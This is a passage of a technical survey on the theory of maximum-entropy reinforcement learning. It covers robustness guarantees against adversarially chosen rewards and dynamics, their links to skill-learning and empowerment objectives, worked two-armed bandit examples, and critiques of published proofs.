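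If the adversary gives arm 1 a probability of $x$, the rewards for arms 1 and 2 are $2 - \ln x$ and $1 - \ln(1-x)$. Against an agent that always chooses arm 1, the adversary moves $x$ towards 1. The reward for arm 1 then falls towards 2, and the agent never collects the reward for arm 2, which grows without bound. The deterministic policy's worst-case return is therefore 2.

The adversary's best response to the MaxEnt policy is $x = 0.731$, which gives both arms a reward of 2.313. The agent can't gain by changing its policy, because the arms are equal, and the adversary can't lower the return by changing $x$. For instance, $x = 0.5$ would give the arms rewards of 2.693 and 1.693 and raise the MaxEnt policy's return to 2.424. The two strategies are a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

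The MaxEnt policy thus has a higher worst-case return than the deterministic one, 2.313 compared with 2. Under the original reward, however, the MaxEnt policy's return is only 1.731, while the deterministic policy's is 2. The MaxEnt policy's return can fall below its worst case because the worst case is taken only over the robust set, which does not include the original reward.

### Which rewards the guarantee covers

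With finitely many actions, no probability exceeds 1, so $-\ln q$ is never negative and the adversary cannot lower any reward. In every state, it must raise at least one action's reward by $\ln|\mathcal{A}|$ or more, since otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 1. In the bandit, at least one arm's reward must rise by 0.693 or more.

Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge in an appendix that the rewards in the set are individually "easier" than the original. They also extend the guarantee to even higher rewards, which adds no harder cases. The theorem therefore protects the agent from an adversary that must add reward but tries to put it on actions the agent seldom takes. A designer who overestimated how much an action is worth poses a different problem.

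For continuous actions, however, $q$ is a probability density and can exceed 1. If the actions fill an interval of length 0.5, the uniform density is 2, and an adversary that uses it lowers every reward by 0.693. If the designer measures the same actions in units half as large, the interval has length 1 and the decrease disappears. Whether the set includes such a decrease therefore depends on the units of the actions.

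Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe the set with a budget $\varepsilon$ instead. For finitely many actions, their robust set is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) = \Big\{\tilde r : \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \ln\sum_a e^{\,r(s_t,a) - \tilde r(s_t,a)}\Big] \le \varepsilon\Big\}$$

The inner expression is a soft maximum of the decreases in reward, so lowering rewards uses up the budget and raising them frees some of it. They describe the set as the rewards that are "not too much smaller than the original reward function". Their Theorem 4.1 states that for some positive $\varepsilon$ the worst return over this set equals $J(\pi)$.

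The definitions give a different worst-case value, by a calculation that does not appear in the paper. Write $d(a)$ for the decrease in the reward of action $a$ in some state. Because KL divergence is never negative,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,d(a) \le \ln\sum_a e^{d(a)} - \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

Over a whole episode, the agent's expected loss is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ minus its total entropy, and the adversary can reach this limit. This gives

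$$\min_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - \varepsilon$$

The theorem's equality therefore holds at $\varepsilon = 0$ and fails for every positive budget. The published proof replaces the budget with a penalty, a standard step, but leaves out the accompanying constant $-\varepsilon$. If the budget is the same for every policy, the constant is too, so the MaxEnt policy still has the best worst case and only the return it guarantees changes.

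The same formula shows how large a budget must be to cover lower rewards. If the adversary lowers every action's reward by $c$, the soft maximum is $c + \ln|\mathcal{A}|$, so the budget must be at least that large for each step. Even the original reward, with $c = 0$, needs a budget of $\ln|\mathcal{A}|$. For the bandit this is $\ln 2$, and the returns are:

| Policy | Original reward | Worst case, $\varepsilon = 0$ | Worst case, $\varepsilon = \ln 2$ |
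|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.307 |
| MaxEnt, (0.731, 0.269) | 1.731 | 2.313 | 1.620 |
| Each arm half the time | 1.5 | 2.193 | 1.5 |

To also cover a drop of 0.5 in both arms, the budget must be at least 1.193, and at that budget the MaxEnt policy's guaranteed return falls to 1.120. So "not too much smaller" describes the set accurately only when the budget exceeds $\ln|\mathcal{A}|$ per step, and the full budget is subtracted from the guarantee. Eysenbach and Levine are more careful in the paper's introduction, where they warn that the robustness does not extend to the training reward itself.

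Over several steps the adversary has more freedom, because the budget limits an average over the states the policy visits. Even when $\varepsilon$ is zero, the adversary can lower rewards in one state and raise them in another to compensate. The 2021 set also depends on the policy, unlike the 2019 set, so two policies may face different sets of rewards.

### Divergence in place of entropy

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, repaired the set by measuring randomness differently. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$:

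$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\,D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

If the reference policy chooses all actions equally often, the divergence is $\ln|\mathcal{A}|$ minus the entropy. The two objectives then differ only by a constant and have the same optimal policy. The constant does matter for the guarantee, which promises a return at least as large as the objective. With the divergence, the robust set consists of rewards $r'$ that satisfy, in every state,

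$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{\,(r(s,a) - r'(s,a))/\alpha} \le 1$$

The original reward meets this condition exactly. In the bandit, the set has a budget of $\ln 2$, and the guaranteed return is 1.620. That is a plausible return when the arms' rewards are 2 and 1, whereas the entropy objective, 2.313, exceeds both rewards.

The worst-case decrease in each action's reward is $\alpha\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$. The adversary lowers the rewards of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does and raises the rewards of the others. Against the MaxEnt policy in the bandit, it lowers arm 1's reward by 0.380 and raises arm 2's by 0.620, so that both arms give a reward of 1.620. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that this equality between actions also holds at the optimum in longer problems, where the decrease equals the action's *advantage*, its long-run value minus the value of the state.

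They illustrate this in a small grid where the agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the cell just left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down, towards the water. An agent trained with a strong penalty can withstand large changes of this kind, but its objective is lower. With a weak penalty, the agent acts almost deterministically and can withstand only small changes.

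Even this set excludes any reward that is lower for every action. By Jensen's inequality, the average reward over actions, weighted by $\pi_0$, cannot fall in any state, so the adversary can lower the reward for some actions only if it raises the reward for others.

The divergence also resolves a puzzle about temperature. In both papers, Eysenbach and Levine found that putting more weight on entropy makes the robust set smaller, which they called "somewhat surprising". The bandit shows why. An equal increase in both arms belongs to the entropy-based set only if it is at least $\alpha\ln 2$, which is 0.693 at a temperature of 1 and 6.93 at a temperature of 10. Brekelmans and colleagues subtract this amount by switching to the divergence, and the set then grows with the temperature. For the bandit, their formulas give:

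| Temperature $\alpha$ | Probability of arm 1 | Limit on the drop in arm 1 | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 0.07 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.69 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 6.93 | 1.51 |

At a temperature of 10, the set allows arm 1's reward to fall by more than three times its original value, provided that arm 2's rises enough. But the guaranteed return is then barely above 1.5, the average an agent would earn under the original reward by picking either arm with equal probability. Eysenbach and Levine note that robustness to more rewards isn't always desirable, because the only policy that can withstand every change may be one that does nothing.

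### Other objectives and the meaning of the worst reward

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a version of the connection between penalties and adversaries for any objective that is a concave function of the state–action occupancy, not only those regularised with entropy. Such objectives include imitation learning, where the agent tries to match an expert's occupancy, and exploration that maximises the entropy of the occupancy without any reward.

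Their adversary may choose any reward, but it incurs a penalty that depends on the objective. When the objective uses the divergence from a uniform policy, the penalty in the bandit is $\tfrac12\sum_a e^{\,r(a)-r'(a)} - 1$. The adversary does best by setting both arms' rewards to 1.620, where the penalty is zero. If it lowered both to 1, the agent would receive only 1, but the penalty would be 0.859, for a total of 1.859.

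Husain and colleagues also prove that the policy trained with the penalty is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's reward. They consider this striking, since it connects an altered objective to ordinary reward maximisation. For entropy-type penalties, though, another of their results makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. The worst reward has the form

$$r^*(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

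for some function $V$ of the state. In the discounted sum of these rewards, each $V(s')$ cancels the term that follows it, which leaves only the value of the starting state. Every policy therefore has the same return under $r^*$, and every policy is optimal for it, as in the bandit where both arms pay 1.620. Being optimal for the worst reward does not distinguish the trained policy from any other. What distinguishes it is that its own worst case is the best available.

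### Starting from the rewards that might occur

A designer usually has some idea of how the reward could be wrong and wants a policy that withstands those errors. In MaxEnt RL, however, the objective determines the set of errors the policy withstands. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts with the set instead. It proves that, for any set of possible reward errors in each state, a policy's worst-case value equals its ordinary value with a penalty. The penalty in each state is the largest expected loss that an error in that state's set can cause.

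Suppose the vector of the two bandit rewards may be wrong by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. If the agent chooses arm 1 with probability $p$, the worst such error lowers its expected return by $0.5\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. This penalty is smaller for a random policy, but not by enough to make the MaxEnt policy better here. Always choosing arm 1 has a worst-case return of 1.5, compared with 1.342 for the MaxEnt policy.

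Randomness begins to help once the possible error exceeds 1, the amount that would lower arm 1's reward to arm 2's. With an error of up to 2, always choosing arm 1 guarantees a return of 0, while the MaxEnt policy guarantees 0.173, close to the best possible value of 0.177. So the entropy bonus is useful when the designer is unsure which action is better. If the designer is sure of the ranking and unsure only of the amounts, the bonus lowers even the worst-case return.

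A penalty can also make a policy robust without making it random. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with two actions, whose rewards are 1.1 and 0.8, and a weak penalty based on the squares of the action probabilities. The optimal policy always takes the first action. In the worst case for this policy, the first action's reward falls to 1.05 and the second's rises to 0.95, so the agent still has no reason to switch.

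Eysenbach and Levine propose a way to aim MaxEnt RL at a chosen set of rewards. The designer trains the agent on a lower reward $r^*$ that satisfies, for every reward $r'$ in the chosen set and in every state,

$$\sum_a e^{\,r^*(s,a) - r'(s,a)} \le 1$$

The MaxEnt objective under $r^*$ is then a lower bound on the agent's return under each of the chosen rewards, and the designer looks for the training reward and policy that maximize this bound. Suppose the bandit's rewards may be either (2, 1) or (1, 2). The best training reward is about 0.687 for each arm. With this reward, MaxEnt RL chooses each arm half the time and guarantees a return of at least 1.380. The policy's expected return is 1.5 under either reward, and no policy has a higher worst-case return.

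On ten test problems with five arms and five possible rewards each, this method's worst-case return averaged 0.91 of the optimum. Choosing arms uniformly scored 0.60, and optimising the lowest reward of each arm separately scored 0.56. The rewards were drawn from a normal distribution and shifted to be positive. The method works only if all the possible rewards are known, and its joint search for a training reward and a policy may not find the best pair.

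They also prove that for any set of rewards, there is some training reward for which the MaxEnt policy is the robust policy. The reward they construct is the logarithm of the robust policy, so a designer would already need to know that policy to write the reward down, which would make training unnecessary.

### Experiments with changed rewards

The 2019 paper tests the main theorem on five-armed bandits. Eysenbach and Levine drew each arm's average payoff from a standard normal distribution and added noise to every observation. The MaxEnt agent estimated the payoffs from the arms it tried and chose arms in proportion to the exponential of its estimates. They compared it with *fictitious play*, an older method for two-player games. Fictitious play alternates between finding the best policy against the average of past rewards and finding the worst reward in the 2019 robust set against the average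 of past policies.

Each method ran on the same ten problems and was scored by its return under the worst reward in the set, as a fraction of the best possible score. The MaxEnt agent converged to the optimum. Fictitious play failed when given only the payoff of the arm it had chosen. A version given the payoffs of all five arms did about as well as the MaxEnt agent, which did not have that information.

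Eysenbach and Levine repeated the comparison in 2021 on four simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments, using five random seeds. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a common MaxEnt algorithm, with an entropy coefficient of 1/5. They compared it with SVG-0, which learns a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus, and with a form of fictitious play that used an adversarial reward for each update. SAC and SVG-0 both did well on the ordinary reward, but only SAC did well on the worst-case reward $r - \ln\pi$.

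These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. A policy's return under $r - \ln\pi$ is its expected reward plus its entropy, which is SAC's training objective except for the weight on the entropy. The bandit score is also the MaxEnt objective, divided by its maximum. Both experiments therefore confirm that MaxEnt algorithms can maximise their own objective, and that methods without an entropy bonus don't happen to maximise it too. Neither experiment tests a reward error that a designer might plausibly make.

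### Changed dynamics

The main result of the 2021 paper concerns changes to the environment's transition rule. To prepare an agent for these, the theory requires training on a *pessimistic* reward:

$$\bar r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \tfrac{1}{T}\ln r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}\big[s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

The logarithm penalises low rewards heavily and requires all rewards to be positive. The entropy term favours actions with unpredictable outcomes, which should be harder for an adversary to exploit. Computing this term requires knowledge of the environment, unless outcomes are equally random everywhere, which makes the term constant. By Theorem 4.2, the MaxEnt objective is at least $T e^{J(\pi)}$ under any transition rule in a robust set with budget $\varepsilon$, where $J$ is computed from $\bar r$.

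This bound has the same missing constant as the reward theorem. Suppose the bandit leads to a single possible next state, so the adversary has nothing to change. The pessimistic rewards are $\ln 2$ and 0, the resulting policy chooses arm 1 two thirds of the time, and the bound is 3, but the policy's reward and entropy add up to only 2.303. This example contradicts the theorem unless the budget is so small that the set excludes even the unchanged environment. Restoring the constant in the proof multiplies the bound by $e^{-\varepsilon}$. With a budget of $\ln 2$, the smallest that includes the unchanged environment, the bound becomes 1.5, and the policy's expected reward is 1.667.

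Eysenbach and Levine prove that the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, and they conclude that robustness needs a fairly large entropy coefficient. Their experiments support this conclusion. In a simulated puck-pushing task, all the agents did well without disturbances, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with large displacements of the puck partway through the task. On tasks where the masses of objects changed after training, MaxEnt RL with a large coefficient performed at least as well as two methods designed for robustness.

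They also searched for the worst position of the hole in a task where a robot inserts a peg. Both MaxEnt RL and standard RL succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only MaxEnt RL succeeded, and beyond that both failed. The MaxEnt agent had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard agent always took the same one. These tests are more informative about robustness than the reward experiments, because the agents had not been trained to maximise the quantity being scored.

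Derman and colleagues reach a more restrictive conclusion, that a penalty on the policy alone accounts for uncertain rewards but not uncertain dynamics. To cover both, they add a second penalty that depends on the value function, because an error in the assumed transitions does more harm when the possible next states differ greatly in value.

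## How the two guarantees relate

The minimax theorem for skills and the robustness theorem for MaxEnt RL both describe a game against an adversary who sets the reward, and their proofs use the same piece of convex analysis. But neither theorem implies the other, and the two methods lead to different behaviour when there is no reward. In the three-action example, MISL mixes a1 and a2 equally, while MaxEnt RL takes all three actions equally often.

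### The shared duality

For any distribution $q$ and any reward $r$,

$$\ln\sum_s q(s)\,e^{r(s)} = \max_{\rho}\big[\langle\rho,r\rangle - D(\rho\,\|\,q)\big], \qquad D(\rho\,\|\,q) = \max_{r}\Big[\langle\rho,r\rangle - \ln\sum_s q(s)\,e^{r(s)}\Big]$$

where $\rho$ ranges over all distributions. Each function determines the other, a relation known as *convex duality*. The skill proof uses the left equation to find the learner's best adaptation and the right one to find the adversary's best reward.

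MaxEnt RL needs only the right equation, applied to actions and with $q$ replaced by 1 throughout. The divergence then becomes negative entropy. If the adversary adds $u(a)$ to the reward of each action, the equation implies

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) \ge \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \ln\sum_a e^{-u(a)}$$

In the 2019 robust set, $u = -\ln q$, so the last term is zero and the adversary has to add at least the entropy.

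In both guarantees, the adversary's best choice involves the logarithm of a ratio. In the skill theorem, the worst reward is $\ln(\rho^+/q)$ plus a constant. In MaxEnt RL with a reference policy $\pi_0$, the worst change to the reward is $-\alpha\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, and the entropy version replaces $\pi_0$ with 1.

The signs are opposite because the agent has opposite roles in the two games. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes a game in which Nature picks a source from a known set and a decision maker picks a code without knowing the source. The decision maker's loss is the average code length. If the set is closed and convex, then under very general conditions Nature's best choice is the source with the highest entropy, which is the hardest to compress. The decision maker's best choice is the code built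 for that source, because it has the smallest worst-case average length.

In MaxEnt RL, the agent is the source, and the adversary builds a code to predict its actions. The skill theorem reverses these roles, with the learner building the code by choosing an initialization and the adversary picking the source by choosing a target.

The two guarantees also use different scores. Grünwald and Dawid also study a *derived game*, which counts only the redundancy (the KL divergence), and its minimax result is the capacity identity behind the skill theorem. Code length and redundancy can favour different codes even for the same set of sources. In the three-action example, a code built for a3 has a worst-case length of 1.096 nats and a worst-case redundancy of 0.426. A code built for the KL centre has a greater worst-case length, 1.250 nats, but its redundancy is at most 0.310.

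### Where the guarantees differ

| | Skill theorem | MaxEnt RL theorem (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | None | Known, but possibly wrong |
| Rewards the adversary may choose | Any reward on states | The training reward minus $\ln q(a \mid s)$ |
| After the adversary's choice | The agent adapts | The policy stays fixed |
| Score | Regret plus KL cost | Return |
| Randomness measured over | States visited | Actions in each state |

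The skill theorem can cover every reward only because the learner adapts to the reward after it is chosen. The MaxEnt RL guarantee is about the return of a fixed policy, so it can hold only for a restricted set of rewards.

In the two-armed bandit with rewards of 2 and 1, the best behaviour by each theorem's standard does worse by the other's. If we treat the chosen arm as the state, the KL centre is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.693 nats from always choosing either arm. The MaxEnt policy, (0.731, 0.269), is 1.313 nats from always choosing arm 2, so it's a much worse start for an unknown reward. But its worst-case return over the robust set is 2.313, compared with 2.193 for the KL centre, because its training used the information that arm 1 is probably the better arm.

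### Three starting points without a reward

MaxEnt RL can also run with all rewards set to zero. Only the entropy bonus then remains, so the best policy takes every action equally often in every state. Eysenbach and colleagues note that such a policy need not visit all states equally often.

In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) measure entropy over states instead. They train one exploration policy to match a target distribution over states. The target can include prior knowledge, such as a low probability for dangerous states. Without such knowledge, the target is uniform and the objective is to maximise state entropy. In the three-action example, the policy with the highest state entropy always takes a3. Its action entropy is zero, so maximising state entropy can produce a deterministic policy.

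| Starting point | Occupancy | Action entropy | State entropy | Largest KL divergence to a vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISL average | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.693 | 0.949 | 0.310 |
| Uniformly random actions | (0.417, 0.417, 0.167) | 1.099 | 1.028 | 0.328 |
| Highest state entropy (a3) | (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) | 0 | 1.096 | 0.426 |

Each starting point is the best by its own measure. State entropy and mutual information disagree because state entropy also counts the entropy within each skill. This within-skill entropy is 0.639 nats for the MISL average, and for a3 it is all 1.096 nats of the state entropy. Lee and colleagues observe that mutual-information methods leave it out and suggest that this may explain why those methods had failed to scale to complex tasks. Including it has a disadvantage in this example, because the environment's noise then counts as much as anything the agent controls,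 and the resulting policy is farther from a1 and a2.

Uniformly random actions do almost as well as the MISL average here, but this depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the list contains a1 twice, the random policy takes a1 half the time, and its largest divergence rises from 0.328 to 0.486. The other two starting points don't change, because a duplicate action doesn't make any new occupancies achievable.

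MISL and state entropy agree if every distribution over states is achievable. The vertices then correspond to policies that spend all their time in one state $s$, and the divergence from such a policy to $q$ is $-\ln q(s)$. A uniform $q$ minimizes the largest such divergence and also has the highest entropy. Uniformly random actions give the same distribution only if they spread evenly over the states, as when three actions lead reliably to A, B and C. In that case all three starting points are uniform, with a largest divergence of $\ln 3$.

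### Searching for a hidden target

Eysenbach and Levine also connected MaxEnt RL to a search problem that has no adversary. In their *meta-POMDP*, the agent repeats episodes until it produces a target trajectory, knowing only the probability $p(\tau)$ that each trajectory $\tau$ is the target. One of their examples is a physician who tries a treatment at each visit until the patient recovers.

The agent keeps the same policy after every failure. If it produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability $\pi(\tau)$, it needs $1/\pi(\tau)$ attempts on average when $\tau$ is the target. Eysenbach and Levine define regret as the expected number of attempts:

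$$\text{Regret}_p(\pi) = \sum_\tau \frac{p(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}$$

(This includes the successful attempt. Leaving it out would lower every policy's regret by one.) To minimise the sum while keeping the probabilities adding up to one, the agent must make $p(\tau)/\pi(\tau)^2$ equal for all targets. Otherwise, moving a little probability to the target with the larger ratio would reduce the regret. The best policy is therefore

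$$\pi(\tau) = \frac{\sqrt{p(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}\sqrt{p(\tau')}}$$

Suppose there are two possible targets, with $p = (0.8, 0.2)$. The best policy tries them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, which takes $0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.8$ attempts on average. Trying them with probabilities $p$ takes $0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.2 = 2$ attempts on average, and so does trying both equally often. Always trying the more likely target has infinite regret, because the agent never succeeds if the other one is right.

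Randomness helps here only because the agent does not learn from failure. An agent with memory would try the more likely target first and switch if that failed, which takes 1.2 attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that ruling out memory is a strong assumption, but they consider it realistic when failing at one task gives no information about which task is the right one.

Setting the reward to $\tfrac12\ln p$ gives the connection to MaxEnt RL. For a single choice, the MaxEnt policy is then proportional to $\sqrt{p}$, the exponential of the reward. In longer problems, the result requires that some policy can produce trajectories in these proportions, and the general proof doesn't show how to find the reward without already knowing that policy. Eysenbach and Levine give an explicit reward for targets that depend only on the last state and action. They also tested the single-choice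 case on ten five-armed bandits, where the MaxEnt agent converged to the policy with the lowest regret. The agent received noisy samples of the reward the theory requires, so the test doesn't show that an ordinary task reward would work as well.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* suggests that MaxEnt RL may work well in practice because it minimises regret in some meta-POMDP, even if nobody knows which one. In the bandit with rewards of 2 and 1, the MaxEnt policy is the best search policy if arm 1 is the target with probability 0.881. But any policy that gives every target a positive probability is the best one for some belief, namely the one proportional to $\pi^2$, so this property doesn't explain much.

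If the agent doesn't know $p$, an adversary can choose it. The regret is linear in $p$, so the adversary does best by making the agent's least likely target the right one, which gives a regret of $1/\min_\tau \pi(\tau)$. With $n$ targets, the smallest probability is at most $1/n$, so the worst-case regret is at least $n$. Only the uniform policy achieves this minimum, and it takes $n$ attempts on average whichever $p$ the adversary chooses.

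In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues use this argument to connect search to skills. They study deterministic environments in which the agent has to end the episode in a hidden goal state. The agent explores with a fixed policy until it finds the goal, then returns there in every later episode. They prove that a uniform distribution over final states gives the lowest worst-case regret, and that maximising the mutual information between the code and the final state produces this distribution, provided that the agent can reach every state reliably. If the hidden goal is a trajectory instead of a state, the best distribution is uniform over trajectories. When every sequence of actions produces a different trajectory, the agent can achieve this by choosing actions uniformly at random, which is what MaxEnt RL does when there is no reward.

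The number of attempts is also related to the KL term in the skill theorem. If a policy reaches state $s$ with certainty, its divergence from the initialization is $-\ln q(s)$, the logarithm of the expected number of attempts to find $s$ by sampling from $q$. The uniform distribution is the best worst-case starting point under both criteria, because taking a logarithm does not change which starting point is best.

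This agreement does not hold when outcomes are noisy. In the three-action example, C is the hardest state to find, taking 10 attempts on average from the MISL average, 6 with uniformly random actions and 3.3 with a3. This order is the reverse of the ranking by KL divergence. The search criterion depends only on the rarest state, whereas the KL divergence weights C by how often the target policy visits it, which is at most 30% of the time. If the hidden target is an action instead of a state, uniformly random actions find it in three attempts on average. The other two starting points may never find it, because each leaves out at least one action.

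### Action entropy in skill learning

A learner can also combine the two objectives. In DIAYN, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues maximise

$$I(s;z) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(a \mid s,z)$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. They argue that a skill with random actions has to stay well away from the other skills, since otherwise a random move could take it to a state where the discriminator would confuse them. The entropy bonus should therefore spread the skills out and make each one less sensitive to disturbances.

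The two terms conflict at the border between skills. When two skills each cover half of a grid world, a skill can move randomly in the interior of its half, but at the border it has to avoid moves into the other half. The resulting loss of entropy is proportional to $1/N$ on an $N \times N$ grid. DIAYN's objective is therefore higher for divisions with short borders, such as one at a doorway.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for a point moving in a box. With a small $\alpha$, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unexplored. A larger $\alpha$ improved coverage, but an even larger one made the skills hard to tell apart. In 600 imitation tasks, a version of DIAYN with less entropy did slightly worse than the standard one.

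Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue against the entropy bonus. They analyse contrastive successor features, a method that gives each skill a direction as its code and rewards it for changing the learned features of the state in that direction. If a policy chooses its actions uniformly at random, its behaviour no longer depends on the code. The expected change in features is then the same for every skill, so it can't match each skill's direction. They count the removal of entropy bonuses among the changes that improved later skill-learning methods. Their main experiments vary the number of skills and the size of the feature space but not the entropy bonus, so they don't measure how much removing it contributed.

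The proof covers only a fully random policy, which DIAYN's objective penalises for being unrecognisable. How much this matters depends on the entropy weight. In the three-action example with two equally likely codes, a weight of 0.1 has almost no effect, and each skill still takes its own action about 99.8% of the time. With a weight of 1, the skills disappear. The code affects the state only through the action, so $I(s;z) \le I(a;z) = \mathcal{H}(a) - \mathcal{H}(a \mid z)$. Adding the entropy term $\mathcal{H}(a \mid z)$ shows that the whole objective is at most $\mathcal{H}(a) \le \ln 3$. Because the actions have overlapping outcomes, the objective reaches this limit only if both skills choose all three actions equally often. In longer episodes, the skills can disappear at a different weight because they have more time to move apart.

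Adding action entropy to the skill-learning objective doesn't give the skills both guarantees. The MaxEnt theorem applies to the reward used in training, which in DIAYN is the discriminator's pseudo-reward, so it doesn't cover a task reward that is given later. The skill theorem applies to the maximum of $I(s;z)$ alone, and the entropy bonus moves the learner away from that maximum.

How much this matters depends on how the agent uses the skills. When the skills disappear in the three-action example, the largest divergence from their average to a vertex rises only from 0.310 to 0.328, so the average is still a good starting point for adaptation. But an agent that has to pick one skill and run it unchanged loses much more. Its regret for a reward of 1 in A rises from 0 to 0.383.

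## When the reward is random and not adversarial

A worst-case reward may be nothing like the tasks an agent will receive. A designer can instead draw the reward from a probability distribution and consider the agent's average return. Ji and colleagues did this for an agent that picks its best finished skill instead of adapting from the average of its skills. In this setting, mutual information guarantees a minimum average return if the rewards in different states are independent and similar in scale, but not for every reward distribution.

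### A lower bound on average return

In Theorem 4.3 of *The Geometry of Empowerment*, each state $s$ has an independent, normally distributed reward with mean zero and variance $1/b(s)$, where $b$ is a reference distribution that gives every state positive probability. If $b$ is uniform over three states, each reward has variance 3.

With this variance, the results don't depend on how finely the designer divides the states. Suppose a state splits into two identical halves, and every skill divides its time equally between them. Each half has half the reference probability, so its reward has twice the variance. Averaging the two independent rewards halves that variance, so the distribution of returns stays the same. If every state had a reward variance of 1, each split would reduce the variance of the returns. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, uses the same distribution,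 with the states in a training dataset as the reference, and calls it a *white noise prior*.

Any fixed policy has an average return of zero under this distribution. An agent with several skills can do better, because it chooses among them after seeing the reward. Its average return is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z \sum_s \rho(s \mid z)\,r(s)\Big]$$

and the theorem states that

$$J \ge \frac{I(s;z)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c = \max_{x>0}\frac{\ln(1+x)}{\sqrt{x}} \approx 0.80$$

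Each nat of mutual information therefore guarantees an average return of about 0.5. Both sides depend on which skills the agent has, but only the right side depends on their weights, so the weights that maximise the information give the strongest guarantee. With the best possible skills, the information equals the potential empowerment of the starting state, which is the KL radius of its occupancy polytope.

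*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) had earlier linked empowerment to average reward for a robot that assists a person without knowing the person's goal. It measures empowerment by the information between the person's actions and future states, and proves that the square root of the discounted sum of this information over time is at most a constant times the person's average return. The proof assumes that rewards are distributed uniformly over a simplex and that the discount factor is close enough to 1. Theorem 4.3 holds for any discount factor and concerns an agent choosing among its own skills.

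### Average return in the three-action example

The figures here for the three-action example are calculated from the theorem's definitions with a uniform $b$ and do not appear in the paper.

The MISL skills are a1 and a2, with 0.310 nats of mutual information, so the theorem guarantees an average return of at least 0.310/2.017, or about 0.154. The difference between their returns is $0.7\,(r(A)-r(B))$, which is normal with a standard deviation of 1.715. The agent gets the larger of the two returns, which is their mean plus half their absolute difference. The mean averages to zero and the absolute difference averages to 1.368, so the agent's actual average return is 0.684.

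An agent that can also choose a3 has an average return of 0.724. Leaving out a3 lowers the average return by about 5%, even though a3 is the best action for 15% of reward directions. When a3 is the best action, not having it lowers the return by about 0.27 on average.

If the agent could keep only two of the three actions, a1 and a2 would also be the best pair for average return. Keeping a1 and a3 would give only 0.382. Adding a3 as a third skill, however, lowers the mutual information and raises the average return. A new vertex always raises $J$, because the agent can ignore it whenever another skill is better. This assumes that the agent can identify the best skill without a penalty for trying the others.

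### The proof and the Gaussian width

The proof rewrites the skills so that all rewards have the same scale. Let $\rho(s)$ be the average occupancy of the skills, and define

$$u_z(s) = \frac{\rho(s \mid z) - \rho(s)}{\sqrt{b(s)}}, \qquad g(s) = \sqrt{b(s)}\,r(s)$$

Each entry of $g$ is an independent standard normal variable. The inner product $\langle g, u_z\rangle$ is the return of skill $z$ minus the return of the average, and the average's own return has mean zero. The agent's average return is therefore

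$$J = \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\max_z\,\langle g, u_z\rangle\Big]$$

The first half of the proof compares a single skill with the average of all of them. The best skill earns at least as much as either, so it earns at least their mean plus half the gap between them. The mean averages to zero. The gap has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\|u_z\|$, the length of the vector $u_z$, so $J \ge \|u_z\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Squaring this and averaging over the skills gives

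$$J \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_z\|u_z\|^2}$$

The second half of the proof bounds the mutual information by the same quantity. KL divergence is at most $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence*, an average of squared relative differences between two distributions. By the definition of $c$, this logarithm is at most $c\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Averaging over states and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $I(s;z) \le c\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_z\|u_z\|^2}$, and the theorem follows.

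In the three-action example, comparing one skill with the average captures only half the benefit of choosing between two equally likely skills, which reduces the figure from 0.684 to 0.342. Replacing lengths with information then reduces it to 0.154.

The formula for $J$ is the *Gaussian width* of the vectors $u_z$. For any bounded set $T$, the Gaussian width is

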